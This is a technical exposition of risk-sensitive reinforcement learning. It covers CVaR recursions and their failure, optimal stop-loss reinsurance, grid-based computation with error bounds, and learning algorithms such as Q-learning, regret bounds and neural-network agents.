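Hau and colleagues proved in 2023 that the recursion can give the wrong answer, however fine the grid. It gives the correct 6.5 in the two-cost example, but not in the following one. The system starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 2 the cost is 90. In state 1 the agent chooses between a sure cost of 100 and a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The level is 1/2. (Hau and colleagues state the example in rewards. The costs here are 100 minus their rewards, which keeps all numbers non-negative.)

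With the sure cost, the total is 100 or 90, and the worst half averages 100. With the gamble, the worst half is 150 with probability 0.2 and 90 with probability 0.3, which averages 114. The agent should take the sure cost, which gives a CVaR of 100. Randomising between the two does not help.

The recursion first asks how much of state 1 belongs to the tail. If this share is u, the share of state 2 is 1 − u, and the formula gives these values:

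| Share u of state 1 in the tail | Sure cost | Gamble | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 94 | 114 | 94 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Highest value over all shares | 100 | 114 | 96 |

The CVaR of each action is the highest value in its column. The recursion instead takes the lower value in each row and then the highest of these, which gives 96, a value that no policy achieves.

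The error arises because the recursion lets the agent see how the opponent has divided the tail before it picks an action. The agent can then gamble when all of state 1 is in the tail and take the sure cost when only a small part is. In reality the agent has to pick one action, and the outcomes of that action determine the tail. Chow and colleagues had assumed that the minimum and the maximum could be swapped.

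Hau and colleagues emphasise that the accumulated-cost method does not have this problem, because its extra choice, the threshold, is also made by minimising. They also prove that a similar recursion works for the Value-at-Risk, for the same reason. The Value-at-Risk formula minimises over the ways of dividing the tail, so the agent can choose its actions inside that minimisation.

### Why the recursion fails

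For a policy that uses only the original state, the recursion gives the correct CVaR. The trouble starts when the action depends on the tail share, as Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain. They show that the recursion gives the correct CVaR of such a policy exactly when one can assign a tail share to every history so that three conditions hold:

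- The shares start at 1 − α and end with the outcomes that really make up the tail.
- At each step, the average of the next shares equals the current share.
- At its assigned share, the rule prescribes the action that the agent actually takes.

In the example above, the recursion produces a rule that takes the sure cost in state 1 at shares up to 0.6 and gambles at higher shares, though both choices are equally good at 0.6. The agent arrives in state 1 with a share of 0.6 and takes the sure cost. The worst half of its outcomes is then all the outcomes in state 1, so the true share there is 1. But at a share of 1 the rule is to gamble, which violates the third condition. The recursion assigns this policy a value of 96, although its CVaR is 100.

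Godbout and Durand prove that such errors always go in the same direction. When outcomes are measured as costs, the recursion can understate a policy's risk but never overstates it, and understating it is the more dangerous mistake for a risk-averse agent.

So far the agent has ended up with the best action, but it no longer does if state 1 offers a third action that costs 105 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. This action has the lowest overall CVaR of the three, at 99, but the recursion never selects it because the sure cost looks better at shares up to 0.6 and the gamble looks better above that. Godbout and Durand analyse a three-action problem from Hau and colleagues in which the recursion also misses the best action.

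They use the same problem to show that no rule based on the state and the tail share can be optimal for all starting tail shares. The best policies for starting tail shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a tail share of 0.5, but each takes a different action there. A better algorithm for computing the rule would not help, because the rule would have to prescribe three different actions for the same state and tail share.

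Godbout and Durand therefore recommend computing a separate policy for each level, as they say the accumulated-cost method does. For CVaR, that method needs less work than they suggest, because one solution of the inner problem for all remaining thresholds can be used for every level. The agent only has to repeat the search for the best starting threshold for each level.

They still see a practical advantage in the tail share because it is bounded, while accumulated rewards may not be. With bounded costs and discounting, however, the relevant remaining thresholds also lie in a bounded range, although this range varies by problem and becomes wide when β is close to 1.

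## Deriving the form of a policy: yearly reinsurance

The extended Bellman equation can show the form of an optimal policy before anyone solves the equation. Bäuerle and Glauner use it to study an insurer that buys reinsurance every year, paying another company to take over part of its claims. They prove that one simple type of contract is enough, whichever disutility function g is selected in the outer problem.

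### The insurer's yearly choice

Let Y be the total claims of one year. A reinsurance contract is a function f that splits Y between the insurer, who pays the retained loss f(Y), and the reinsurer, who pays the rest, Y − f(Y). If f(y) = y/2, each pays half. If f(y) = min(y, a), a stop-loss contract, the insurer pays the total up to the retention a and the reinsurer pays everything above it.

The retained loss can never exceed the claims, and both companies' shares must increase with the claims. If a contract made the insurer pay all losses below 5 but nothing once they reached 5, an insurer with losses of 4.9 would profit from accepting an unjustified claim. If the reinsurer's share could fall as claims rose, the insurer would have a reason to hide losses. Together, the two conditions also force f to rise by between 0 and 1 for each extra unit of claims. This makes the set of contracts compact,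 so a best contract exists.

The reinsurer charges its expected payment plus a percentage θ, called the loading:

p(f) = (1 + θ) · E[Y − f(Y)].

Actuaries call this the expected premium principle. The insurer also collects premiums Z from its own customers, so its surplus changes from x to

x + Z − f(Y) − p(f).

Contracts usually run for one year, so a year is a natural time step. The yearly cost is f(Y) + p(f) − Z, and the insurer minimises a spectral risk measure of the total discounted cost. The resulting value is the capital it needs to cover its risk. Without discounting, the total cost is the initial surplus minus the final one, so the insurer guards against a low final surplus.

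For the one-year problem, Borch proved in 1960 that, under this premium principle, stop-loss contracts minimise the variance of the retained loss, and Arrow found a similar result for expected utility in 1963. In the multi-year version, the insurer can react to earlier losses when it chooses its next contract.

### Making the costs non-negative

In a good year the insurer earns more than it pays, and its cost is negative. Bäuerle and Glauner's theorems require non-negative costs, so they add the largest possible premium income, Z_max, to the cost of every year:

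f(Y) + p(f) + Z_max − Z.

The insurer now records how far its income falls short of the maximum. If customers pay 3 or 4, for example, the shortfall is 1 or 0. Over N years, the change adds Z_max · (1 + β + … + βᴺ⁻¹) to the total under every policy. A spectral risk measure rises by this constant, so the best policy stays the same.

For a fixed g, the shift can change the best policy because g may be steeper at the higher total. The outer problem corrects for this by shifting g as well. With CVaR, the best threshold q rises by the same constant. An insurer that starts from its own disutility function has to make this correction itself by shifting the function.

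### When the surplus drops out

The original state x is the surplus, and the Bellman equation for the inner problem is

J_N(x, s, t) = g(s),

Jₙ(x, s, t) = min over f of E[ Jₙ₊₁(x − f(Y) − p(f) + Z, s + t·{f(Y) + p(f) + Z_max − Z}, βt) ].

The surplus x appears only in the first argument of Jₙ₊₁. The value at the end of the last year is g(s), which does not depend on x. If next year's value does not depend on x, this year's does not either, provided that the same contracts are available at every surplus. By induction, x drops out of the equation, so the insurer chooses its contract from s and t alone, regardless of its initial capital.

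For CVaR, the remaining threshold, a variable added to account for risk, can replace s and t. The insurer then needs only this threshold and the date, not the original state.

Without discounting, the insurer could use its surplus instead of s, because after n years s equals the initial surplus minus the current surplus, plus n · Z_max. With discounting, the surplus no longer determines s, because a large loss ten years ago reduces the surplus as much as the same loss last year but adds more to s.

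The surplus matters again if the insurer cannot buy reinsurance on credit. Bäuerle and Glauner model this with a budget constraint: the premium p(f) must not exceed the surplus x, or must be zero if x is negative. Two insurers with the same s and t but different surpluses may then be able to afford different contracts.

### Why stop-loss contracts are enough

The proof replaces an arbitrary contract f with a stop-loss contract that costs the same and carries less risk. As the retention a increases from 0, the mean of min(Y, a) rises continuously from 0 to the mean of Y, so at some a it equals the mean of f(Y). The reinsurer's expected payment is then the same under both contracts, and so is the premium.

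Suppose an insurer faces claims of 0, 2 or 10 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it keeps half of each claim, its retained loss is 0, 1 or 5, with a mean of 1.3. A stop-loss contract with a retention of 3.5 leaves it with 0, 2 or 3.5, and the mean is again 1.3. The table compares the expected retained loss above various levels under the two contracts.

| Level | Keeping half | Keeping min(Y, 3.5) |
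|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The stop-loss contract is never worse in general, which follows from comparing the probability that the retained loss exceeds a level y under each contract. For y below a, the retained loss under stop-loss exceeds y whenever the claims Y do, and no contract can exceed y more often, because the retained loss is at most Y. For y above a, the retained loss under stop-loss never exceeds y. If we plot each probability against y, the total area under the curve is the mean retained loss, which is the same for both contracts, and the area to the right of any level is the expected excess over that level. The stop-loss curve has at least as much area to the left of any level as the other curve, so its expected excess over that level is no larger.

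The loss under the stop-loss contract is smaller in convex order, meaning that it has the same mean and that every convex function of it has an expectation at least as low. To verify this, it is enough to check the mean and the expected excess over every level d, because convex functions can be built from straight lines and functions of the form (y − d)⁺.

The insurer applies next year's value function, not g, to this year's loss, so that function must be convex too. Suppose it is, and let f₁ and f₂ be the best contracts at accumulated costs s₁ and s₂. Halfway between s₁ and s₂, the insurer can use the average of the two contracts, which satisfies all the conditions on a contract. Its retained loss and premium are the averages of theirs, so for any claims and income, the next accumulated cost is halfway between the two that f₁ and f₂ would give. By convexity, its expected value is at most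 the average of their expected values, and the best contract does at least as well. This year's value function is therefore convex. Since g is convex at the end, the value functions are convex all the way back to the first year.

The insurer can thus replace any year's contract with a stop-loss contract without increasing its expected disutility. Bäuerle and Glauner's convexity result and this argument both still hold over an infinite horizon with discounting.

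### One form for every g

The proof uses only that g is increasing and convex, which is true of every candidate in the outer problem. An optimal g exists by an earlier result, so some stop-loss policy is optimal for the spectral risk measure itself. This conclusion doesn't require finding the optimal g. Even if a numerical search ends at a poor g, the insurer can still restrict itself to stop-loss contracts when it solves the inner problem, so each year it chooses one number instead of a function.

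The best retention still depends on g, s and t. Convex order cannot determine the best retention, because it only compares costs with equal means. Leaving income aside, the mean cost of a contract is the mean of Y plus θ times the reinsurer's expected payment, so two stop-loss contracts that cede different amounts on average have different mean costs.

This example uses the same claims, a loading of 25% and a certain premium income. It covers the last year, with no discounting and g(y) = (y − 6)⁺. The retentions below minimise the expected excess.

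| Accumulated cost s | Remaining threshold | Best retention a | Premium | Possible costs this year | Expected excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 3 or 3.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 or 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1, 3 or 7 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 (no reinsurance) | 0 | 0, 2 or 10 | 2.6 |

The insurer spends exactly its remaining threshold on the premium, so it buys less cover after bad years. Once s reaches 6, the insurer is risk-neutral and saves the loading by keeping all its claims. Changing t or g moves the insurer to another row. For example, at s = 5, either a discount weight of 1/2 or a threshold of 7 gives a remaining threshold of 2, and the best retention falls from 6 to 2.

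Glauner (2020) points out in *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Applications to Dynamic Optimal Reinsurance* that the problem is not myopic even without a budget constraint, so the insurer cannot treat each year as a separate one-year problem.

### What the proof needs

The derivation requires contracts with equal expected payments to have equal premiums. Some reinsurers violate this condition by charging more for rare large payments. For example, the proportional hazard premium raises the probability that the payment exceeds each level to a power, then integrates over all levels. With a square root and no further loading, the reinsurer charges 2.50 for half the claims in the example and 2.91 for everything above 3.5. The insurer must then weigh the lower risk against the higher premium.

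Glauner's thesis assumes that claims and premium income are independent. Without this assumption, replacing a contract with a stop-loss contract can fail. Suppose income falls by 4 whenever claims are 2. Before the reinsurance premium, which is the same for both contracts, the insurer's cost is 0, 5 or 5 if it keeps half the claims and 0, 6 or 3.5 with the stop-loss contract. The expected excess over 5 is 0 if it keeps half and 0.3 with the stop-loss contract.

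**No budget constraint.** Under a budget constraint, an insurer with a surplus of −2 is allowed to pay a premium of 0, and one with a surplus of 2 is allowed to pay 2, but one with the average surplus of 0 cannot pay the average premium of 1. The averaging step then fails, and the value function may not be convex. A stop-loss contract is still optimal in the last year, because it has the same premium as the contract it replaces and only g follows, but the proof does not cover earlier years.

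For a quantile, g is not convex because it has a jump. In the example, the retained loss exceeds 1.5 with probability 0.2 if the insurer keeps half the loss, but with probability 0.5 under the stop-loss contract.

*Dynamic Reinsurance in Discrete Time Minimizing the Insurer's Cost of Capital* (Glauner, 2020) applies a risk measure anew each year instead of once to the total, which can lead to very different contracts. If the risk measure is Value-at-Risk and premium income is deterministic, the insurer can solve a separate one-year problem each year. The future cost of capital is an increasing, left-continuous function of this year's cost. Because Value-at-Risk is a quantile, the Value-at-Risk of the future cost of capital equals that function evaluated at the Value-at-Risk of this year's cost. Minimising the Value-at-Risk of this year's cost is therefore enough.

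The optimal contracts cover a layer of the claims. The insurer pays the first part, the reinsurer pays the next part up to the Value-at-Risk of the claims, and the insurer pays the rest. At level 0.75 with a loading of 25%, the insurer in the example buys cover for the first 2 units of claims at a premium of 1.25. If claims reach 10, it pays the other 8 itself. Value-at-Risk at this level does not reflect that outcome, which the stop-loss contracts are designed to prevent.

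### A two-year calculation

In the 2021 journal version, Bäuerle and Glauner add a numerical solution that the original preprint lacks. It covers two years without discounting, with CVaR at level 0.99 and a loading of 10%. Yearly claims follow an exponential distribution with parameter λ, cut off at its 99.9% quantile. They report that the best first-year retention is 96% of the largest possible claim for λ = 1 and 99% for λ = 0.125.

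These retentions cannot be optimal for the problem as stated. For λ = 1 the mean claim is about 1, so ceding everything in both years costs a certain amount of about 2.2. The largest claim is about 6.9, and if the insurer keeps 96% of that, the CVaR of its first-year retained loss alone is above 5. Any first-year retention above 2.2, which is less than a third of the largest claim, is worse than ceding everything.

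The reported retentions should also not vary with λ. Changing λ only multiplies all claims by a constant. Premiums and CVaR scale by the same factor, so the best retention, as a share of the largest claim, stays the same.

For a single year, one can find the optimum by hand. As long as the retention a is below the 99% quantile of the claims, the CVaR of the retained loss is a itself. Increasing a by a small amount ε therefore raises the CVaR by ε and lowers the premium by about 1.1 · P(Y > a) · ε. These changes cancel when P(Y > a) = 1/1.1, which for λ = 1 gives a retention of about 0.095, or 1.4% of the largest claim.

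## Computing the policy on a grid and learning it from data

If the original state takes finitely many values, a program can store the lowest expected excess W(x, z) in a table, with one entry for each state x and each remaining threshold z on a grid. If the agent doesn't know the probabilities, it has to learn the table from the costs it observes or train a neural network to replace the table.

### The algorithm for CVaR

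Suppose there are finitely many actions and possible costs, and every cost lies between 0 and C̄. As before, W equals V(x) − z when z is negative, where V(x) is the lowest expected cost from state x, and W equals 0 once z reaches C̄/(1 − β). The table therefore only has to cover thresholds z between 0 and C̄/(1 − β).

1. Solve the ordinary problem to find V(x) for every state.
2. Place thresholds at 0, Δ, 2Δ and so on up to C̄/(1 − β), and set W to 0 at all of them.
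3. For every state x, threshold z and action a, compute the next threshold z′ = (z − c)/β for each possible cost c. If z′ is negative, use V(x′) − z′. If it is C̄/(1 − β) or more, use 0. Otherwise round z′ down to the grid and look up W there. Average over the outcomes, multiply by β, and store the lowest result over all actions as the new W(x, z), together with the action that gave it.
4. Repeat step 3 until no entry changes by more than a small tolerance ε.
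5. Compute q + W(x₀, q)/(1 − α) for every threshold q on the grid, and choose the q with the lowest value.
6. Run the policy from z = q. After each cost, update and round z as in step 3, and look up the next action. Once z is negative, follow the risk-neutral policy.

The values outside the grid stay fixed, so each sweep multiplies the difference between any two tables by at most β. The program can therefore start from any table. When it stops, W is within βε/(1 − β) of its limit.

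In the earlier problem, the agent chooses in every period between a sure cost of 0.5 and an even chance of 0 or 0.9, with β = 0.9. The lowest CVaR at level 3/4 and the best threshold are both 5. A grid with a spacing of 0.03 does not contain 5, but it does contain 5.01. From 5.01, a cost of 0.5 leads to about 5.011, which the program rounds down to 5.01. The program therefore finds no excess at this threshold and reports a CVaR of 5.01.

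### How much error the rounding causes

Consider first an agent that minimises E[g(C)] for an increasing g with Lipschitz constant L, so that g changes by at most L times the change in the total cost. If the program rounds every cost up by at most η, the total rises by at most

η + βη + β²η + … = η/(1 − β).

The computed expected disutility of any policy then exceeds its true value by between 0 and Lη/(1 − β). The program chooses a policy whose computed disutility is no higher than that of the truly optimal policy, and so is at most Lη/(1 − β) above the true minimum. The chosen policy's true disutility is no higher than its computed one, so the agent loses at most Lη/(1 − β).

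Rounding a threshold amounts to rounding a cost. Because z′ = (z − c)/β, lowering z′ by Δ has the same effect as raising c by βΔ. For a fixed q, the CVaR formula uses the function q + (y − q)⁺/(1 − α), which has L = 1/(1 − α), so the error is at most

βΔ/((1 − β)(1 − α)).

Muni and colleagues prove this bound for the CVaR itself. It is 20 times as large at level 0.95 as for the mean.

Accounting for the search over q removes the factor 1/(1 − α). Rounding raises the total cost by at most βΔ/(1 − β) in every outcome, so it raises CVaR by at most that amount, which is the increase a sure cost of the same size would cause. Restricting q to the grid adds at most Δ. The computed CVaR is therefore too high by at most Δ/(1 − β) at any level α.

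With β = 0.9, costs of up to 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, a spacing of 0.01 is enough. The grid then has 1,001 thresholds, so the table for a problem with 50 states has 50,050 entries. With β = 0.99, the range is ten times as wide and the spacing has to be ten times as fine, so the table grows to about 5 million entries.

A function g that requires both the accumulated cost and the discount weight needs a far larger grid. The program can use the date instead of t, but it has to round s in period-0 money, and those rounding errors do not shrink over time. For L = 1 and the same β, costs and permitted error, ignoring all costs after the first 51 periods uses up half of the permitted error. To keep 51 rounding errors within the other half, the program needs steps of about 0.001, or 10,200 levels of s. With 50 states and 51 dates, the grid has 26 million entries.

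Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, treat the undiscounted case with T periods and rewards of at most 1. They round every reward up to a multiple of η, which multiplies the number of states by T/η. Their theorem gives a loss of η, but the errors from T roundings can add up to Tη. Their advice to choose η = ε/T for an error of ε is consistent with Tη.

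### Signs of a faulty calculation

A grid that ends too early can make the computed CVaR too low or too high. Suppose that β = 0.9 and that the cost is 0 in the first period and 1 in every later one. The discounted total is certain to be 9, so the CVaR is 9 at every level. The grid should extend to 10, but suppose it ends at 5. From any threshold between 4.5 and 5, the first period leads to a threshold above 5. If the program assumes no excess there, it reports a CVaR of about 4.5. If it moves the threshold back to 5, it reports about 95 at level 0.95. Both errors are easy to recognise because CVaR always lies between the expected cost and the largest possible total, here both 9. The results also change when the grid is extended.

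At the lower end of the grid, the algorithm can wrongly converge to zero. Costs enter the algorithm only through the values V(x′) − z′ at negative thresholds. If the program moves negative thresholds up to 0 instead of using these values, every entry shrinks by a factor of at least β per sweep and the table tends to 0. All actions then look equally good, and the search over q picks the lowest threshold on the grid and returns it as the CVaR.

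Simplifying the cost function before the calculation begins causes a different error. The cost often depends on the next state, as when a shop's revenue depends on how much it sells. Many programs replace such a cost with its average for the current state and action, which leaves the expected total unchanged but makes the distribution too narrow. In the two-cost example, the risky choice would become a sure cost of 5, which is better than the safe cost of 6. The agent would always gamble, and the computed CVaR would be 6.5 instead of the true 7.

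Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect for a shop that can stock up to two items and faces a random demand of 0, 1 or 2. They estimated the distribution of the total discounted reward under a fixed policy, assuming it was roughly normal, and compared it with simulations. The estimated probability of staying below a given level was off by up to 0.145 with the averaged rewards and up to 0.012 with the actual rewards. Averaging also changed the computed maximum probability of exceeding a target by up to 0.150.

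They fix this by turning every transition into its own state, so that each state has a single reward. This can require many more states. An agent that already tracks s or z doesn't need these extra states, because it can update the variable with the cost it actually incurred and average over the cost and next state jointly. Comparing the computed distribution with a simulation reveals the error.

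Thresholds can also diverge over time. In the example with a sure cost of 0.5 per period, a threshold of 5 stays constant, but an agent that starts at 4.99 is 0.01 away from it. Every step divides this gap by 0.9, so it exceeds 1 after 44 periods and 10 after 66. Discounted to period 0, the gap is still only 0.01, and a table with the right values outside its range can handle it. A neural network, however, may receive thresholds unlike any in its training data.

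Ávila Pires and colleagues observed a failure of this kind in an agent they trained to optimise CVaR. Estimation errors sometimes led to a starting stock for which all actions looked equally good. The agent then acted at random, its stock grew by a factor of 1/β per step, and eventually no future reward could make a difference. The failure showed up as a total reward of exactly zero, which is poor at every CVaR level.

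### Charging costs as they arise

An agent that learns from experience faces one more difficulty. In the Bellman equation for W, no period has a cost of its own, and the excess appears only at the end. Over an infinite horizon the end never comes, so the agent receives no feedback. Muni and colleagues avoid this with their function U(x, z) = W(x, z) − (−z)⁺, whose equation charges the agent in every period for the change in the excess:

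(c − z)⁺ − (−z)⁺.

If all costs are non-negative, they do not count as long as they fit within the remaining threshold. In the period in which they exceed it, only the excess counts, and all later costs count in full.

After discounting, each charge equals g(s + t·c) − g(s) with g(y) = (y − q)⁺, the step-by-step payment described earlier. The charges therefore add up to (C − q)⁺ − (−q)⁺, the excess of the total cost minus a constant that depends only on the starting threshold. An example from their paper, with β = 1/2, q = 0 and two refunds, shows the bookkeeping:

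| Period | Cost | Remaining threshold z | Charge | Discounted charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 3 and later | 0 | −2, −4, −8, … | 0 | 0 |

The charges add up to 0.25, as do the discounted costs, −1 + 1.5 − 0.25. The threshold is 0, so the total exceeds it by 0.25.

Value iteration for U converges from any bounded starting function. This matters for learning because it is hard to make a neural network, or a table filled from samples, keep the special form that Bäuerle and Ott's proof requires. For non-negative costs, U is also constant in z on either side of the grid, equal to V(x) for negative z and 0 for z above C̄/(1 − β). A program can therefore move any threshold outside the grid to the nearest endpoint without causing an error.

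Muni and colleagues also check the result by running the program twice, once with thresholds rounded down and once with them rounded up. Rounding down overstates the costs, so the policy the program finds has a true CVaR no higher than the computed one. Rounding up understates the lowest possible CVaR, so the two computed values bracket it.

For an agent that does not know the probabilities, they adapt Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate for every state and action and corrects it after each observed step. In their version, after the agent takes action a in state x and observes the cost and the next state, it computes the next threshold for every z on the grid and updates all of the corresponding estimates, so it does not have to visit every combination of state and threshold. The estimates converge to the solution on the grid with probability 1 if the agent tries every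 action in every original state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

Even with the new charges, most episodes produce no charge at the best threshold for level 0.95. Under the optimal policy, at most one episode in 20 exceeds that threshold, and when costs are non-negative, only those episodes produce a charge. Updating every threshold lets the agent use the other episodes too, because their costs would have exceeded a lower threshold.

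Muni and colleagues tested both algorithms on a simulated robot that crosses a 4-by-5 grid. Each step costs 1 in fuel, or 10 in a crater, and β is 0.9. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips, mostly sideways. The program used 5,000 thresholds between −110 and 110 and filled the table only once for all levels. They then simulated 10,000 journeys for each level.

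As the level rose, the robot entered fewer craters and the cost of its worst journeys fell. At high levels its CVaR was better than that of a risk-neutral robot, the only benchmark in the experiment. The learned policies closely matched those computed from the known probabilities, except at levels between about 0.4 and 0.5, where the robot switches from a short corridor to a longer, safer route. Q-learning settled after about 50,000 training iterations.

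The spacing in this experiment was 0.044. For that spacing, their bound allows a CVaR error of about 0.4 at level 0 but about 40 at level 0.99, on a scale where the largest possible total is 100. The argument that includes the search over q gives about 0.44 at every level. (With non-negative costs, the half of the grid below 0 is also unnecessary, because U is constant there.)

### How many episodes the agent needs

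Convergence in the limit does not limit how much the agent loses while it learns. Regret measures this loss as the sum, over K episodes, of the difference between the objective value of the best policy and that of the policy the agent used. Bastani and colleagues proved the first regret bound for CVaR. The bound also holds for other weighted averages of quantiles if the weights are bounded, a condition that excludes Value-at-Risk.

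Their agent plans with a deliberately optimistic model. After every episode it estimates the probabilities from all its data, then shifts some of the probability to an imaginary state in which it incurs no costs. It shifts more for actions it has seldom tried, which encourages it to explore them. It then solves the extended problem for this model and follows the resulting policy for one episode.

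With S states, A actions and T periods per episode, the regret is at most of order

T^(3/2) · S^(3/2) · √(A · K) / (1 − α),

apart from logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode therefore falls in proportion to 1/√K. No algorithm can achieve a better rate in K, because the class of objectives includes the expected reward, for which this rate is already the best possible.

The constants are too large for the bound to be useful in practice. With 20 states, four actions, 20 periods and level 0.95, the bound requires about 350 trillion episodes to guarantee, with 95% probability, an average loss below 1 on a scale from 0 to 20. Bastani and colleagues note that the dependence on S is worse than in the best results for expected reward, and expect that a more careful construction could improve it.

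A bound that grows with the number of states is of little use for large problems. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Risk-Sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, keep the rate of √K but replace the number of states with a measure of the complexity of the agent's set of candidate models or value functions. This set must contain the true model or value function. The result holds for every risk measure that is Lipschitz in the distribution function, and the regret bound is proportional to the Lipschitz constant. For 20 periods with rewards of at most 1, this constant is 400 for CVaR at level 0.95, but about 485 million for entropic risk with γ = 1. The guarantee covers the number of episodes but not the computing time. In the model-based version, the agent has to search over all policies and all models that fit the data before every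 episode.

The same state augmentation also works when the agent learns from human feedback. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider an agent that never sees its rewards and learns them from human comparisons, up to M of which an attacker may reverse. When the transition probabilities are known, the agent's regret for CVaR grows as √(K/(1 − α)) plus a term proportional to M/(1 − α).

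### Neural networks in place of the table

A table is infeasible when the state is an image or a list of joint angles. Ávila Pires and colleagues' agent, DηN, builds on an existing algorithm in which a neural network predicts quantiles of the future total for every action. DηN gives the network the stock as an additional input and ranks actions by the expectation of a chosen function of the sum of stock and future total, instead of by the mean.

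Ávila Pires and colleagues found it essential to vary the starting stock at random during training. The user can then set different goals for a single trained network by changing the starting stock. They demonstrated this on 4-by-4 grids, training 30 agents for each task and testing each agent over 200 episodes per goal.

In one task, the agent had to produce a specified total. It could collect refunds of 2 in one corner and incur costs of 1 in another, with β = 0.997. When the target was a total refund of 7, it obtained 6.95 on average, and when the target was a total cost of 8, it incurred 7.87. Across eight targets, the average error never exceeded 0.15. In a version with β = 1/2 and only the refund of 2, the agent matched all five targets to two decimal places by choosing when to collect the refund, since waiting reduces the refund's discounted value.

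In the CVaR task, the agent could walk to a safe refund of 1 or to a risky refund of 3, whose neighbouring cells cost 2 with probability 1/2. It mostly chose the safe refund at high CVaR levels and chose the risky one more often as the level fell. The task demands precision because, after discounting, the bad outcome of the risky route is only about 0.006 worse than the safe refund.

Results were less accurate when the agent had to balance two goals, finishing quickly and collecting a minimum refund. For a minimum of 1, the agent took 11.6 steps on average, although 8 would have been enough. Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained DηN on the video game Pong. They could get one agent to reach various specific scores by changing the starting stock.

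DηN chooses from a short list of actions. Drug doses and motor forces can take any value in a range, and for such problems Moghimi and Ku use an actor-critic method, which trains two kinds of network. The critic predicts the distribution of the remaining total R from the extended state (x, s, t), and the actor proposes an action. In terms of costs, training adjusts the actor so that it lowers

E[g(s + tR)]/t.

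Dividing by t does not change which action is best, but it keeps the training signal from fading as the discount weight shrinks. The program updates g during training, using the critic's predictions. It trains two critics and uses the more pessimistic one to guard against overoptimistic predictions.

Other versions learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Such an agent cannot try out an action to correct a wrong prediction, so training keeps its choices close to the actions in the data.

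The table shows results for the variant without random actions, which generally did best. The objective was a weighted sum of mean and CVaR. Each cell gives the mean score, then the average score over the worst tenth of outcomes for the HIV task (a drug treatment simulation) or the worst fifth for the three simulated robots. A random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100.

| Task | Static risk measure | Same algorithm, risk-neutral | Risk measure applied at every step |
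|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, live | 97.7 / 93.3 | 82.2 / 76.4 | 78.6 / 69.9 |
| Hopper, live | 101.2 / 99.1 | 100.1 / 95.3 | 54.4 / 46.6 |
| Walker2D, live | 97.2 / 93.6 | 82.3 / 67.0 | 80.2 / 27.3 |
| HIV, recorded data | 76.0 / 43.7 | 71.8 / 37.3 | 49.1 / 10.9 |
| HalfCheetah, recorded data | 52.8 / 38.6 | 52.8 / 43.2 | 52.1 / 19.2 |
| Hopper, recorded data | 54.2 / 43.4 | 68.3 / 56.6 | 36.5 / 27.4 |
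| Walker2D, recorded data | 88.7 / 81.9 | 86.3 / 69.8 | 26.0 / 6.5 |

(For recorded data, the last column shows whichever of two competing methods had the better tail score.)

The methods in the last column rank actions by the risk of the remaining total and ignore what has already happened. In the two-cost example, such an agent always played safe and missed the best policy. These methods' low scores are due partly to this flaw and partly to their different learning algorithms, as Moghimi and Ku acknowledge. When they changed only the risk measure in a simulated trading task, the agent that applied it at every step was more cautious and earned less on average.

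The risk-neutral version of the same algorithm is a cleaner baseline. Compared with it, agents that learned by interacting with the simulated robots improved in both the mean and the tail. When agents learned from recorded data, the static objective made the tail worse for two of the three robots. Moghimi and Ku suggest that this happened because few samples fall in the tail, so the critic's estimates there are noisy, and the actor relies heavily on them.

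The results also varied widely between training runs. Moghimi and Ku trained agents to divide a portfolio between US shares, gold and cash, and tested them on the last fifth of a 20-year price history. Minimising CVaR alone raised the tail score from 0.8 to 33.2 and lowered the mean score from 100.0 to 87.4. But the standard deviation of the tail score across runs was 40.6, and the largest loss from peak to trough stayed at about 24%. Putting a weight of 0.2 on the mean gave nearly the same tail score, 30.7, but reduced the standard deviation to 15.9 and the largest loss to 15%.
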